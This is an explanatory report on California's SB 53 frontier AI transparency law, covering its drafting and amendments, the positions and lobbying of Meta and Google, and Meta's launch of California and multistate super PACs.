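# Meta and Google on California's SB 53, and Meta's California super PAC

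## The California bill and the rules on election money

Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law that requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from their most powerful models. State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote it, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025. It took effect on January 1, 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Google and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, both build the kind of AI models the law addresses. In August 2025, while the bill was still in the Assembly, Meta announced a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums, to back state candidates who favour light regulation of AI.

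### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 53 was Wiener's second attempt, after SB 1047 in 2024. The earlier bill covered models whose training took 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on September 11, describes SB 1047's requirements. Developers would have had to write safety protocols before training began, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, check before release whether it could cause critical harm, and hire an outside auditor. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. A new state Board of Frontier Models would have issued guidance and updated the bill's scope. If a model caused death, injury or property damage, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, and 30% for a repeat offence.

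Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He was open to state regulation, writing that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but that its rules had to be based on evidence.

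He then commissioned a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. Their June 2025 report used the slogan "trust but verify" and called for developers to disclose their risks and safeguards, along with an incident reporting system, whistleblower protection and third-party assessments. It also cautioned against thresholds based on developer size, advice that SB 53 did not follow.

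Wiener introduced SB 53 on January 7, 2025, before the report existed. On *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare, he said he began with the two least controversial pieces of SB 1047, the whistleblower protections and CalCompute (a planned public computing cluster for research), and added the report's recommendations once he had them (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025). So when the Senate passed the bill 37–0 on May 28 (FastDemocracy, *Artificial intelligence models*, 2025), it did not yet include the parts that companies later fought over. Wiener described SB 1047 as a liability law and SB 53 as a transparency law. The working group's leaders said in a statement that the new law moved the state towards the principles in their report (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*,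 2025).

### What the law requires

Most of the duties turn on the term "catastrophic risk". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

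- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did them, with no meaningful human oversight;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

Risks from information that is already public elsewhere do not count, nor do risks from lawful federal government activity. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

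A large frontier developer has to do the following.

- Publish a frontier AI framework, a document that explains how it tests for catastrophic risk, what thresholds it uses, how it secures its models and how it responds to incidents. It must follow the framework and review it every year.
- Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model, including summaries of its risk assessments and of the part outside evaluators played.
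- Report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.
- Send the same office confidential summaries of the risks from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.
- Leave certain employees free to report dangers to the authorities, and give them an anonymous channel inside the company.

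Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. A developer can be penalized for failing to publish or report required information, making false statements, or breaking its own framework, but causing a catastrophe is not in itself a violation. Separately, employees covered by the whistleblower rules can sue the developer over retaliation and seek an injunction.

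The law sets no safety standard that a model must meet. Wiener went further on the podcast, saying a developer with no safety policy could say so and accept the public embarrassment. That fits poorly with the enacted wording, under which a large frontier developer "shall write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, though the company mostly decides what goes into it.

### Whether Meta and Google are covered

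Under SB 53, a developer is a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. It is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Meta took in about $165 billion in 2024, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, took in about $350 billion. Both figures are hundreds of times the bill's revenue threshold.

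Computing power is harder to check from outside. The count includes the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, so a model can cross the threshold after its original training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's largest Llama 3 model took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, a little over a third of the threshold. Google's technical reports on the Gemini models of that period gave no count. These reports don't show whether later, larger models cross the threshold, and the law doesn't require developers to include operation counts in their transparency reports.

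Commentators have mostly assumed that SB 53 covers Google and Meta. The San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit newsroom, listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI as the only companies the law regulates, but gave no training figures for any of them. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the sort of firm the law covers. The Assembly committee's staff cited Gemini 2.0 as an example of a frontier model, but they used the term in its everyday sense of an advanced system and gave no operation count. It is reasonable to treat Google and Meta as intended targets, but the published numbers do not prove that a particular model from either company met the legal test. The drafters seem to have recognized this problem, since the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions each year, partly to develop a test that outsiders can verify.

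### What changed between July and September

The bill was at its most demanding in mid-July 2025, when the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a long set of amendments with Wiener's agreement and passed it 10–0. By September 5, much of what those amendments added was gone. The committee's staff listed the later changes in the September analysis and wrote that they were made to "address opposition concerns". The table compares the July amendments with the September text.

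| Subject | July 16 | September 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Revenue threshold for a large developer | $100 million | $500 million |
| Highest penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Whistleblowers protected | Employees, contractors, freelancers, unpaid advisers and board members | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Theft or alteration of model weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) | Report every case | Report if it results in death or injury |
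| Risk assessments of internal use | Publish | Send confidential summaries to the state |
| Changes to the law's scope | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, on advice from the Department of Technology |

The revenue change made no difference to Meta and Google, since both were far above either figure. The loss of audits mattered more. An auditor would have checked each year whether a company was following its own safety document, with access to any material needed for the check. Without audits, the state depends heavily on what companies disclose and on employees who report problems.

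The cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million was smaller in practice than it appears. The July text applied the $10 million ceiling only to a second or later violation that was knowing and that created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. A first violation of that kind was already capped at $1 million. An unknowing and harmless mistake carried a fine of at most $10,000, and a first offender had 30 days to fix it without a fine. The September text dropped those tiers and the grace period, which is why business groups, still unsatisfied, complained of a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error.

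A few changes made the bill stricter. In July the committee lowered the casualty threshold from more than 100 people to more than 50. In September the bill gained a second tier of developers, those above the computing threshold with revenue of $500 million or less. These developers must publish a basic transparency report and report incidents, but the penalty clause does not cover them.

Critics thought the bill had been weakened considerably. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with threats to civilisation, told the Public Press that the theft of model weights should be "a huge, huge red flag", because it makes the entire model insecure, which leads to injuries. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill, said anyone with full control of a stolen model can train away its safeguards. The newspaper also noted that companies may redact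 trade secrets from their published documents and that the law gives officials no power to inspect the redacted parts, whereas SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General inspect them.

The whistleblower section drew the most regret from former supporters. The Signals Network, which represents whistleblowers, called the narrower definition "concerning" in a later San Francisco Public Press article. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said the protection had shrunk to certain people in certain parts of a company. The newspaper overstated the limits when it argued that, outside a predicted catastrophe or a violation of the law, employees are protected only after harm has occurred. Under the enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, a covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger"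 resulting from a catastrophic risk, but nobody has to have been hurt. Other employees also keep their rights under older California law to report violations. The critics have a stronger case about who is covered, since a contractor who tests models for dangerous behaviour, for instance, has no protection under the new section.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's sponsoring organisations, defended the narrowing. He told the newspaper that if too many people could claim protection, some would use it unfairly against their employers, and that the sponsors wanted AI companies to be able to keep their trade secrets. "We also take seriously the concerns of a lot of the frontier labs," he said. Woodside defended the law's emphasis on disclosure, saying that it produces evidence for later regulation.

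Gandhi also said that AI companies, which he did not name, had pressed Wiener's team about insiders revealing proprietary information. The public record does not show which company asked for which change, so it would be a guess to credit Meta or Google with the end of the audits or any other single edit. Wiener's spokesman, Erik Mebust, said the amendments came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. He named Anthropic as a source of technical assistance and said that Wiener had talked with TechNet, a trade association. When the Public Press asked who had sought particular edits, Wiener said he could not recall many of the details, and his office declined to answer. The newspaper then requested legislative records. The Senate Rules Committee released letters sent to other committees but no direct communications with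 Wiener or his staff, citing a legal exemption.

The Assembly passed the bill on September 12, by a vote of 57 to 7 according to the Public Press, and the Senate approved the amended version 29 to 8 the next day.

### How California regulates election money

In 2025 and 2026, an individual or company can give a candidate for the California Legislature up to $5,900 per election. The primary and the general election count separately, so a company could give one Assembly candidate a total of $11,800.

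Independent expenditures have no limit. These are payments for things like advertising and mail that support or oppose a candidate without coordinating with a candidate's campaign. The US Supreme Court has treated caps on such spending as a violation of free speech since 1976, and in 2010 it extended that protection to corporations. A super PAC is a committee set up to make these expenditures, and one company can supply all of its money. The committee must disclose its donors and spending to the state, so reporters can trace where the money came from and which races it went into.

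A super PAC may spend without limit only if it acts independently of the candidate's campaign. It may praise a candidate, attack the opponent and choose its races, but it may not give the candidate more than the ordinary limits allow or plan its advertising with the campaign. If it coordinates an advertisement, state law treats the cost as a contribution to the candidate, subject to the contribution limit.

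## What Meta and Google said and did about the bill

Meta and Google openly opposed SB 1047 in 2024. In 2025, neither registered a position on SB 53. Trade associations, some of which the two companies fund or belong to, publicly argued against the bill. Meta praised it after the Legislature passed it, while Google appears to have said nothing about it in public. Reporters nonetheless wrote that both companies lobbied against SB 53.

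### Their objections to SB 1047

Both companies wrote to lawmakers about the 2024 bill. Meta said the bill would "deter AI innovation in California", and Google said it would make the state "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", according to Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024).

Meta had a further reason to object because it released its Llama models for anyone to download and modify, and SB 1047 would have made developers partly responsible for what others did with such models. The AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta, IBM and many startups, complained about this in an open letter, saying companies have little or no control over a model once someone else has downloaded it, as Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported. Some academics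 shared the worry about open models. Fei-Fei Li, who later co-led Newsom's working group, called the proposal "troubling".

Pluribus News reported that Google, OpenAI and Meta all attacked SB 1047 while insisting that they supported reasonable regulation. Meta's support for balanced regulation in its later comments on SB 53 therefore doesn't necessarily mean it had changed its mind.

### From Wiener's letters to the September hearing

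In July 2025, as he expanded SB 53, Wiener wrote to Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic asking for comments. Project Liberty, a nonprofit that works on technology and society, described the letters as an attempt to win AI companies' support, and said that most industry executives stayed neutral and did not publicly oppose the bill. Wiener called the text "a working draft" and invited anyone with feedback to contact his office, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

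Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025) reported on August 27 that he was still negotiating with "tech opponents" before a vote in the Assembly Appropriations Committee. The amendments of September 5 followed.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection heard the amended bill on September 11. Neither Meta nor Google is on the list of registered positions at the end of its staff analysis. Anthropic is among the more than fifty supporters listed. The staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions since the amendments, but that warning applies to groups that had already taken a position.

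Diane Dixon, the committee's vice chair, asked Wiener why the large platforms weren't taking a position. He said he couldn't speak for them. When Dixon pointed out that he had met with them, he repeated this and added that they weren't there that day, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). A few minutes earlier, he had named Google, Meta and OpenAI as examples of companies that should carry heavier obligations than startups. The committee passed the bill 12–1.

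A company's absence from the list shows only that it did not submit a position to the committee. It could still have argued for or against the bill in meetings with Wiener, other legislators or the governor's office.

### What the trade associations argued

The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, the Chamber of Progress, the Business Software Association, the Consumer Technology Association and the Los Angeles County Business Federation opposed SB 53 outright. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), TechNet and the Insights Association registered as "oppose unless amended", meaning that they would drop their opposition if the bill changed in ways they named.

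Google and Meta are both members of CCIA. The Chamber of Progress receives funding from companies including Google, according to Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*. Google also reported paying CalChamber almost $100,000 and TechNet $2,500 for lobbying in 2025. The associations therefore probably knew what the two companies thought, but these ties don't show that either company asked for the associations' positions, because the associations also have other members to satisfy.

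CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet objected to the bill in a joint letter, which the committee's staff quoted at length. The groups thanked Wiener for the amendments and listed the further changes they wanted.

Their first complaint was that the bill based its requirements on a developer's size instead of the model's risk. They cited DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, as proof that a small firm can build a powerful model, and quoted the working group's caution against thresholds based on developer size. The letter said the bill covered models above the computing threshold "only if" their developers had at least $500 million in revenue, but this was out of date, because the September text gave smaller frontier developers lighter duties. Extending the full duties to those developers would not have reduced Google's or Meta's own.

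The request that bears most directly on Meta was for the bill to state that a developer's obligations end when an unaffiliated party substantially changes its model. The associations specifically mentioned open-source models. The request was a milder version of the AI Alliance's complaint about SB 1047, and it had less force against SB 53 because SB 53 is a disclosure law.

The associations objected to sending the Office of Emergency Services summaries of internal risk assessments every three months. They called the schedule unnecessary and warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might get hold of the material. They also thought developers should be exempt from disclosing trade secrets, rather than having to justify each redaction. The bill addressed some of these concerns by exempting the summaries from public records requests, requiring the office to restrict access to staff with a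 specific need, and letting a developer propose a different reasonable schedule. The security concern is still fair, because the bill's wording can't ensure that a state emergency agency will keep such files safe from a capable foreign intelligence service.

They also argued that existing whistleblower law was enough, and that a special rule for one industry would cause confusion. Existing law already protects employees who report illegal conduct or unsafe workplaces. But the working group had pointed out that a company might release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law, and an employee who reported that might not be protected.

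The associations also wanted 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty. They asked for more flexibility in the 15-day deadline for incident reports, since a company may not know all the facts by then. The bill let developers amend a report later but gave them no grace period for violations.

The associations' requests would have narrowed SB 53 but left it a disclosure law. A year earlier, the industry had tried to stop a bill that could have blocked a model's release.

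They did not get the further changes. Two days after the final vote, CCIA repeated its objections about developer size and modified models in *California Wraps Up Legislative Session With AI, Chatbot Measures Under Consideration* (2025). CCIA and the Chamber of Progress then urged Newsom to veto the bill, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*.

### Meta's praise and the reports of its opposition

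Meta spokesperson Jim Cullinan told TechCrunch on September 23 that SB 53 was a step towards regulation that balances safeguards with innovation, though it had room for improvement. The Legislature had passed the bill on September 13, and Newsom signed it on September 29.

Meta was slightly more positive about the bill after the signing. It said it "supports balanced AI regulation" and called the law "a positive step in that direction", in a statement quoted by KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Fortune (2025) attributed the statement to another spokesperson, Christopher Sgro, who added that Meta looked forward to working with lawmakers to protect consumers while fostering innovation.

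News outlets interpreted these statements differently. KQED wrote that AI developers other than Anthropic "got behind Wiener's effort" this time. The Times of San Diego (2025) described "begrudging support", and Tech Policy Press, citing Politico, noted that neither Meta nor OpenAI had openly championed the bill. The more cautious readings fit the dates better, because Meta made both of its statements after legislators had finished voting. Meta also never registered as a supporter.

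Politico and the San Francisco Standard reported that Meta lobbied against SB 53. GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* described Meta and OpenAI as "among the largest and most vocal opponents" of the bill.

The GovTech article is weak evidence for that description. It quotes a letter from OpenAI to Newsom, but no letter, testimony or statement from Meta. It mixes lobbying on the bill with donations to super PACs. It also says the law covers companies that invested more than $100 million in a model, a threshold that belonged to SB 1047. "Vocal" is an odd word for Meta, since its silence had come up at the committee hearing.

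The narrower claim, that Meta lobbied against the bill in private, is plausible and compatible with its later praise. The July text included independent audits and a broader whistleblower section, and Meta could have fought that version and then accepted the one without those provisions. Or it may have disliked the bill to the end and seen no advantage in criticising a law that the governor was about to sign. Meta's public statements are consistent with either explanation.

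### Google's silence

No named Google spokesperson or executive appears to have commented publicly on SB 53. The San Francisco Standard reported that Alphabet lobbied against the bill and preferred uniform federal rules. Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *California governor signs sweeping AI law* (2025) also listed Google, with Meta, OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, among the companies that had pushed for a federal law to stop states from passing their own. That push concerned state AI laws in general, so it doesn't show what Google asked for on SB 53.

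California makes companies that employ lobbyists report how much they spend and which bills they try to influence, but the reports do not include the company's position on each bill. A company that lists SB 53 may have wanted it to fail, to pass, or to pass with changes.

Positions on bills appear separately, in testimony and in letters to committees. CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom, collects them in its Digital Democracy database. Its profile *Google Inc* lists three recent positions, which are support for two bills about the organisation that runs the electricity grid and opposition to AB 1043, a bill on online age verification. The profile lists no position on SB 53.

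Google normally lobbies on bills without publicly taking a side. It registered to lobby on 17 California bills in 2025 and by September had publicly stated its position on only one of them, according to The Markup's *Google wasn't against this privacy bill, officially*.

That bill, AB 566, required web browsers to offer a setting that lets users automatically tell websites not to share their personal information. Google makes Chrome, the most widely used browser, and earns money from online advertising. It took no public position on the bill, but in April 2025 it emailed small business owners to warn that the bill would "hurt your ability to use online ads to reach customers", and asked them to sign a petition against it. The petition carried the name of the Connected Commerce Council, a lobbying group that Google funds. CalChamber and TechNet also opposed the bill.

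Assembly member Josh Lowenthal, who wrote AB 566, did not know about the emails until a reporter asked him. Before the final vote he delayed the bill's start to 2027 and added liability protection for browser companies. He said only that he had taken input from "colleagues and stakeholders", so it isn't clear that Google's campaign produced either change. Google did not respond to The Markup's requests for comment.

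The AB 566 case shows that Google is not necessarily neutral on a bill when it registers no position. But it doesn't prove anything about what Google did on SB 53. AB 566, a privacy bill, threatened a core part of Google's business, while SB 53 mainly required the company to publish and follow safety documents, and no similar email campaign against SB 53 has come to light.

Payments to trade associations are just as easy to misread. Google gave CCIA $7 million in the third quarter of 2024, when SB 1047 was before the Legislature. CalMatters (2024) reported that the money went towards fighting bills that would have made Google help pay for journalism. AI regulation was one target of Google's lobbying that year, according to The Markup, but the $7 million can't be used to measure that lobbying.

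### The argument over a patchwork of state laws

Google and Meta's clearest shared objection was to states regulating AI at all. They wanted federal preemption, a national law that overrides state laws on the same subject. OpenAI and Meta gave SB 53 soft support while warning that differing state rules could hold back American innovation, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*.

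Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz told Reuters that the biggest danger of SB 53 was the precedent of states taking the lead, which would create "a patchwork of 50 compliance regimes" that startups could not afford to navigate. His firm also argued that state AI laws could violate the Constitution by excessively burdening interstate commerce.

New York's Legislature had already passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, which also required safety frameworks and incident reports. The committee's staff compared the two bills. New York's gave developers 72 hours to report a critical incident, while California's gave them 15 days in most cases. New York's set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat, while California's limit was $1 million. A company active in both states would have to track two sets of rules, and other states were considering their own bills.

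This would be more of a nuisance than a barrier for Google and Meta, which could follow the stricter deadline everywhere and have the lawyers to manage the rest. McCune's argument about startups is better in principle, but it doesn't fit SB 53 well because the bill reserved its most demanding duties for large companies.

Wiener agreed that a single federal law would be best but said nobody should expect one soon. Congress "has never passed even a basic data privacy law", he told the September hearing, "so I'm not holding my breath". Anthropic said in its letter of support that it also preferred federal rules, but that AI development would not pause while Washington reached agreement. Newsom presented the law as a model for use while the country lacked a comprehensive federal policy, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. Wiener responded to the worry that California would drive companies away by saying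 that the law applies to anyone doing business in the state, wherever the company is based.

SB 53 also partly addresses the patchwork problem. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an equivalent standard for incident reporting if it is at least as strict and is meant to address catastrophic risk. The bill stops California's cities and counties from adding their own rules for frontier models. Neither provision gives companies what federal preemption would, because California decides whether a federal standard is good enough, and a weaker one would not displace the state's rules.

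### What compliance involves

Both companies had taken some steps towards what the law requires before it took effect. Anthropic told the committee that SB 53 would formalise what many leading developers already did, and named Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, among those with published safety practices similar to its own. Meta had published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025. Wiener said at the hearing that the large labs had all made safety commitments and that the bill called for them to be open about how they kept them.

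The law makes those commitments harder to abandon. A company could previously rewrite or ignore a voluntary policy at little legal risk. A large frontier developer must now follow its framework, and if it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. For each model's transparency report, it can use the model card that developers already release, which describes the model's abilities and test results, if the card contains the required information.

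This makes it fairly easy to check whether Google or Meta has published a document, but much harder to check whether the company is doing what the document describes. A company that redacts anything must describe and justify the redaction and keep the full text for five years. The state's own reporting will add little about individual companies. The Office of Emergency Services' first annual report to the Legislature on safety incidents is not due until January 1, 2027, and it must combine the incidents and leave out the developers' names. The Attorney General's annual report on whistleblower complaints starts on the same date and is also anonymous.

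## Meta's launch of a California super PAC in August 2025

On August 26, 2025, Meta announced a super PAC called Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across (Meta) California. It said the committee would back state candidates of either party who embraced AI development, and promised to spend tens of millions of dollars without giving an exact budget. Politico, which broke the news, said the committee would probably benefit candidates who favour loose regulation. It also reported that Brian Rice, Meta's vice president of public policy, and Greg Maurer, another policy executive, would probably lead the committee, according to Engadget's *Meta is launching a California super PAC*.

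Three weeks later, Meta had still not decided who would choose the candidates or whether to promote them on its own social media products. It said it would decide both once the committee was running, according to *Meta created its own super PAC to politically kneecap its AI rivals* (Nguyen, 2025) in The Verge.

### Meta's reasons

Rice argued that California needed legislators who would protect its AI industry, because the industry matters to American growth, jobs and competitiveness and Sacramento's regulatory environment "could stifle innovation, block AI progress". The claim about regulation is weakly supported. In the statement, Meta named no bill, gave no estimate of what any rule would cost, and didn't say whether it expected the harm to come from slower research or from companies leaving the state.

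The argument is stronger against many laws together than against any one of them, because rules on chatbots, hiring software, pricing algorithms and frontier models might each be manageable but together create a lot of legal work. Meta made roughly this case in Fox Business' *Meta launches California Super PAC to support pro-AI policy candidates*, warning that the AI bills before the Legislature could slow development. The National Conference of State Legislatures had counted more than 50 of them that year, but that number overstates the burden, since many bills fail or pass in narrower form.

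Newsom's office replied that California had not become the country's centre of innovation by "turning its back on new technology", and that growth needed appropriate guardrails. A large AI industry has grown under California law, but that is weaker evidence of how rules that had not yet passed would affect it.

Meta also wanted candidates who would let parents decide how their children use technology. On its page about political activity, Meta says it supports laws requiring app stores to verify users' ages and get a parent's approval before a child downloads an app. Such laws would put much of the work on Apple and Google, which run the main app stores, so Meta and Google have opposing commercial interests on at least one subject in the super PAC's platform.

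### The launch and SB 53's calendar

Meta announced the super PAC in the last weeks of the legislative session, while SB 53 was pending in the Assembly Appropriations Committee.

- **August 20:** The committee put SB 53 on its suspense file, where it holds bills that cost the state money until it decides on them together.
- **August 26:** Meta announced its California super PAC.
- **August 29:** The committee released SB 53 with amendments, by a vote of 11 to 1.
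- **September 13:** The Legislature finished passing the bill.
- **September 23:** A Meta spokesperson described SB 53 as a step towards balanced regulation. Meta launched a second super PAC the same day.
- **September 29:** Newsom signed the bill, and Meta called it "a positive step".

The California State Assembly's *Assembly Second Reading File* (2025) lists the committee's dates and vote. The independent audits were removed and the revenue threshold was raised on August 29, according to the Assembly Appropriations Committee's *Preliminary Results* (2025).

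There is little evidence that Meta's announcement frightened legislators into dropping the audits. Wiener was already negotiating with the bill's opponents. The committee ruled on more than 200 bills that day and amended a large share of them, including bills on wildfires and kitchen countertop dust.

Meta may also have planned the super PAC well before announcing it. A CalMatters analysis in Piedmont Exedra's *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026) dates the company's first transfer to the committee to July 2025. If that is right, Meta was funding the committee in the month when SB 53 was at its strictest, though this would not show that the bill was the reason.

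In August 2025, Meta created a super PAC to oppose strict AI regulation, yet in September it praised an AI law that it had reportedly lobbied against. The praise may have been a way to accept defeat gracefully.

Alternatively, Meta may have decided to accept one narrow disclosure law while it fought the growing number of other state bills. What its representatives said on September 23 supports this explanation. One spokesperson spoke well of SB 53, while Rice complained of "a growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations" across the country. By then the bill no longer required audits, and much of what remained resembled things Meta already did voluntarily.

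This explanation also has a weakness, because SB 53 is part of the patchwork of state laws, along with New York's RAISE Act, and Meta never explained why California's law was acceptable when state-by-state rules in general were not. Even so, the explanation fits the dates and the company's wording better than a plain contradiction does, since a company can tolerate a law it didn't want.

The super PAC could hardly have limited its support to opponents of SB 53. Both houses passed the bill by large majorities, so few incumbents would have qualified.

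### Other bills Meta lobbied on

Of the other California bills in 2025, AB 1064 is the most clearly tied to Meta's lobbying. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote it to stop companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of harmful conduct, such as encouraging self-harm or having sexual exchanges. Meta had a direct stake in the bill because, as Tech Policy Press reported, lawsuits and news reports had alleged such conduct with young users by chatbots from Meta, OpenAI and others.

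CalChamber, TechNet and CCIA opposed AB 1064, arguing that it would chill innovation and cover many tools it was not meant for. Meta lists all three among its memberships, though it says membership does not mean it endorses their positions. Meta and Google both named AB 1064 in their lobbying reports, and both companies' spending rose sharply in the second half of 2025, according to the Daily Journal's *Tech lobbying surge may signal momentum for AI rules*. The reports don't show which side either company took, but Bauer-Kahan said social media companies had spent more than $1 million on new lobbyists in the last week of the session to fight her.

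Newsom vetoed AB 1064, writing that its broad restrictions could amount to a total ban on minors using AI. EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* records that a milder chatbot bill, SB 243, became law. Several trade groups had come to accept SB 243 after legislators weakened it.

*Countdown in Sacramento, Big Tech's Super PAC Surge*, a newsletter from the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for tighter rules on large technology companies, described Meta's second super PAC as "meant explicitly to target bills like these", referring to AB 1064. "Explicitly" goes too far, because Meta had spoken only of poorly written state proposals in general. Still, SB 53 was not Meta's only reason to care about who sat in the Legislature, and AB 1064 arguably mattered more to its business.

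### One company's money and Zuckerberg's control

Companies often donate to super PACs, but campaign finance experts told Nguyen that it was exceedingly rare for a company to create its own, especially one controlled by a single person. Airbnb set up a super PAC for New York City's 2025 mayoral election, and Uber has several, including one in California. Nguyen writes that neither company is as wealthy as Meta or has as many competitors with a stake in the same rules.

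A coalition has to agree on goals that suit all its members. The cryptocurrency companies that funded super PACs in 2024 wanted friendlier rules for their whole industry, even when they disagreed about candidates. Meta doesn't need anyone's agreement, so it could attack a candidate who supports AI but prefers policies that help a rival. Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center, which works on election law, told Nguyen that Meta was free to bring in partners but would give up control if it did.

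Nguyen then argued that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had "essentially created his own personal California super PAC". The argument depends on Meta's share structure. Most of Zuckerberg's shares carry ten votes each, while ordinary shares carry one, so he has a majority of the votes despite owning a minority of the stock. Other shareholders cannot outvote him if they dislike Meta's political spending.

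Rick Hasen, an election law professor at UCLA, called the committee a way for Zuckerberg "to spend the company's money on his political choices". Nguyen compared Zuckerberg with Elon Musk, who spent more than $235 million of his own fortune on super PACs in the 2024 election. All of Meta's shareholders, by contrast, bear the cost of its super PAC.

Meta says that executives' personal political preferences do not influence its contributions. Its head of global policy oversees political spending, and a board committee of independent directors supervises the policy on contributions. These procedures don't remove Zuckerberg's power, since his votes can decide who sits on the board.

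The Verge's argument is therefore sound about who has the final say but weaker about what happened, because nobody has produced evidence that Zuckerberg picked a candidate or ordered the launch. Hasen was careful to say only that Meta would not have a super PAC if Zuckerberg didn't want one. Gizmodo's *Zuckerberg Gets a Personal Political Piggy Bank With Meta Super Pac* treated the personal super PAC as an established fact.

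Meta's business interests and Zuckerberg's own largely coincide on AI regulation, so spending on that subject doesn't show whose interests the super PAC serves. Spending on causes far from Meta's business would be better evidence that it serves Zuckerberg's personal interests. Hasen said that nothing prevented the committee from taking up other causes, and Nguyen pointed to ballot measures, congressional redistricting and the 2026 race for governor.

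### Critics and Meta's reply

Sacha Haworth, the Tech Oversight Project's executive director, told Nguyen that the timing was "designed for maximum intimidation". Lawmakers learned of the new super PACs just before they were due to vote on the session's final bills and Newsom had to decide which to sign. Haworth said the threat to a legislator was that a technology company would pay to help an opponent win. She didn't think Meta needed to persuade voters of anything.

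Catherine Bracy, who founded TechEquity, a nonprofit that supports AI regulation, made a similar argument in the CalMatters analysis. She said legislators "see that war chest" and worry that a company might one day use it against them, which would mean a super PAC can affect votes without spending anything.

Meta told CalMatters that the money would help elect candidates of any party who "support and defend the American tech industry". This reply did not address the complaint about intimidation.

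The complaint is hard to test, because a legislator who drops a bill out of fear is unlikely to admit it. The Legislature passed both SB 53 and AB 1064 less than three weeks after Meta's announcement, which is evidence against the strongest version of the complaint. Fear of a well-funded opponent could still have softened amendments or discouraged new bills. Haworth had no direct evidence that Meta chose the date to intimidate anyone, and a company preparing for the 2026 elections had ordinary reasons to start in the summer of 2025.

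### The American Technology Excellence Project and Leading the Future

Meta launched the American Technology Excellence Project on September 23 to do similar work in other states. Spokesperson Rachel Holland said the company was putting "tens of millions" into it and wanted to fend off poorly crafted technology bills, of which state legislators had introduced about 1,100 that year, according to Axios' *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation* (2025). She could not yet say which states would come first. The three aims she gave, American technology leadership, AI progress and parental control, were the same as the California super PAC's.

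The two committees differed mainly in geographic scope. A California committee could not influence legislatures elsewhere, and 38 states had already adopted new AI laws in 2025, Quartz reported. Meta also put outside consultants from both parties in charge of the new committee. They were Brian Baker, a Republican strategist whom Zuckerberg had hired in 2024 to improve his relations with Republican officials, and Hilltop Public Solutions, a Democratic firm.

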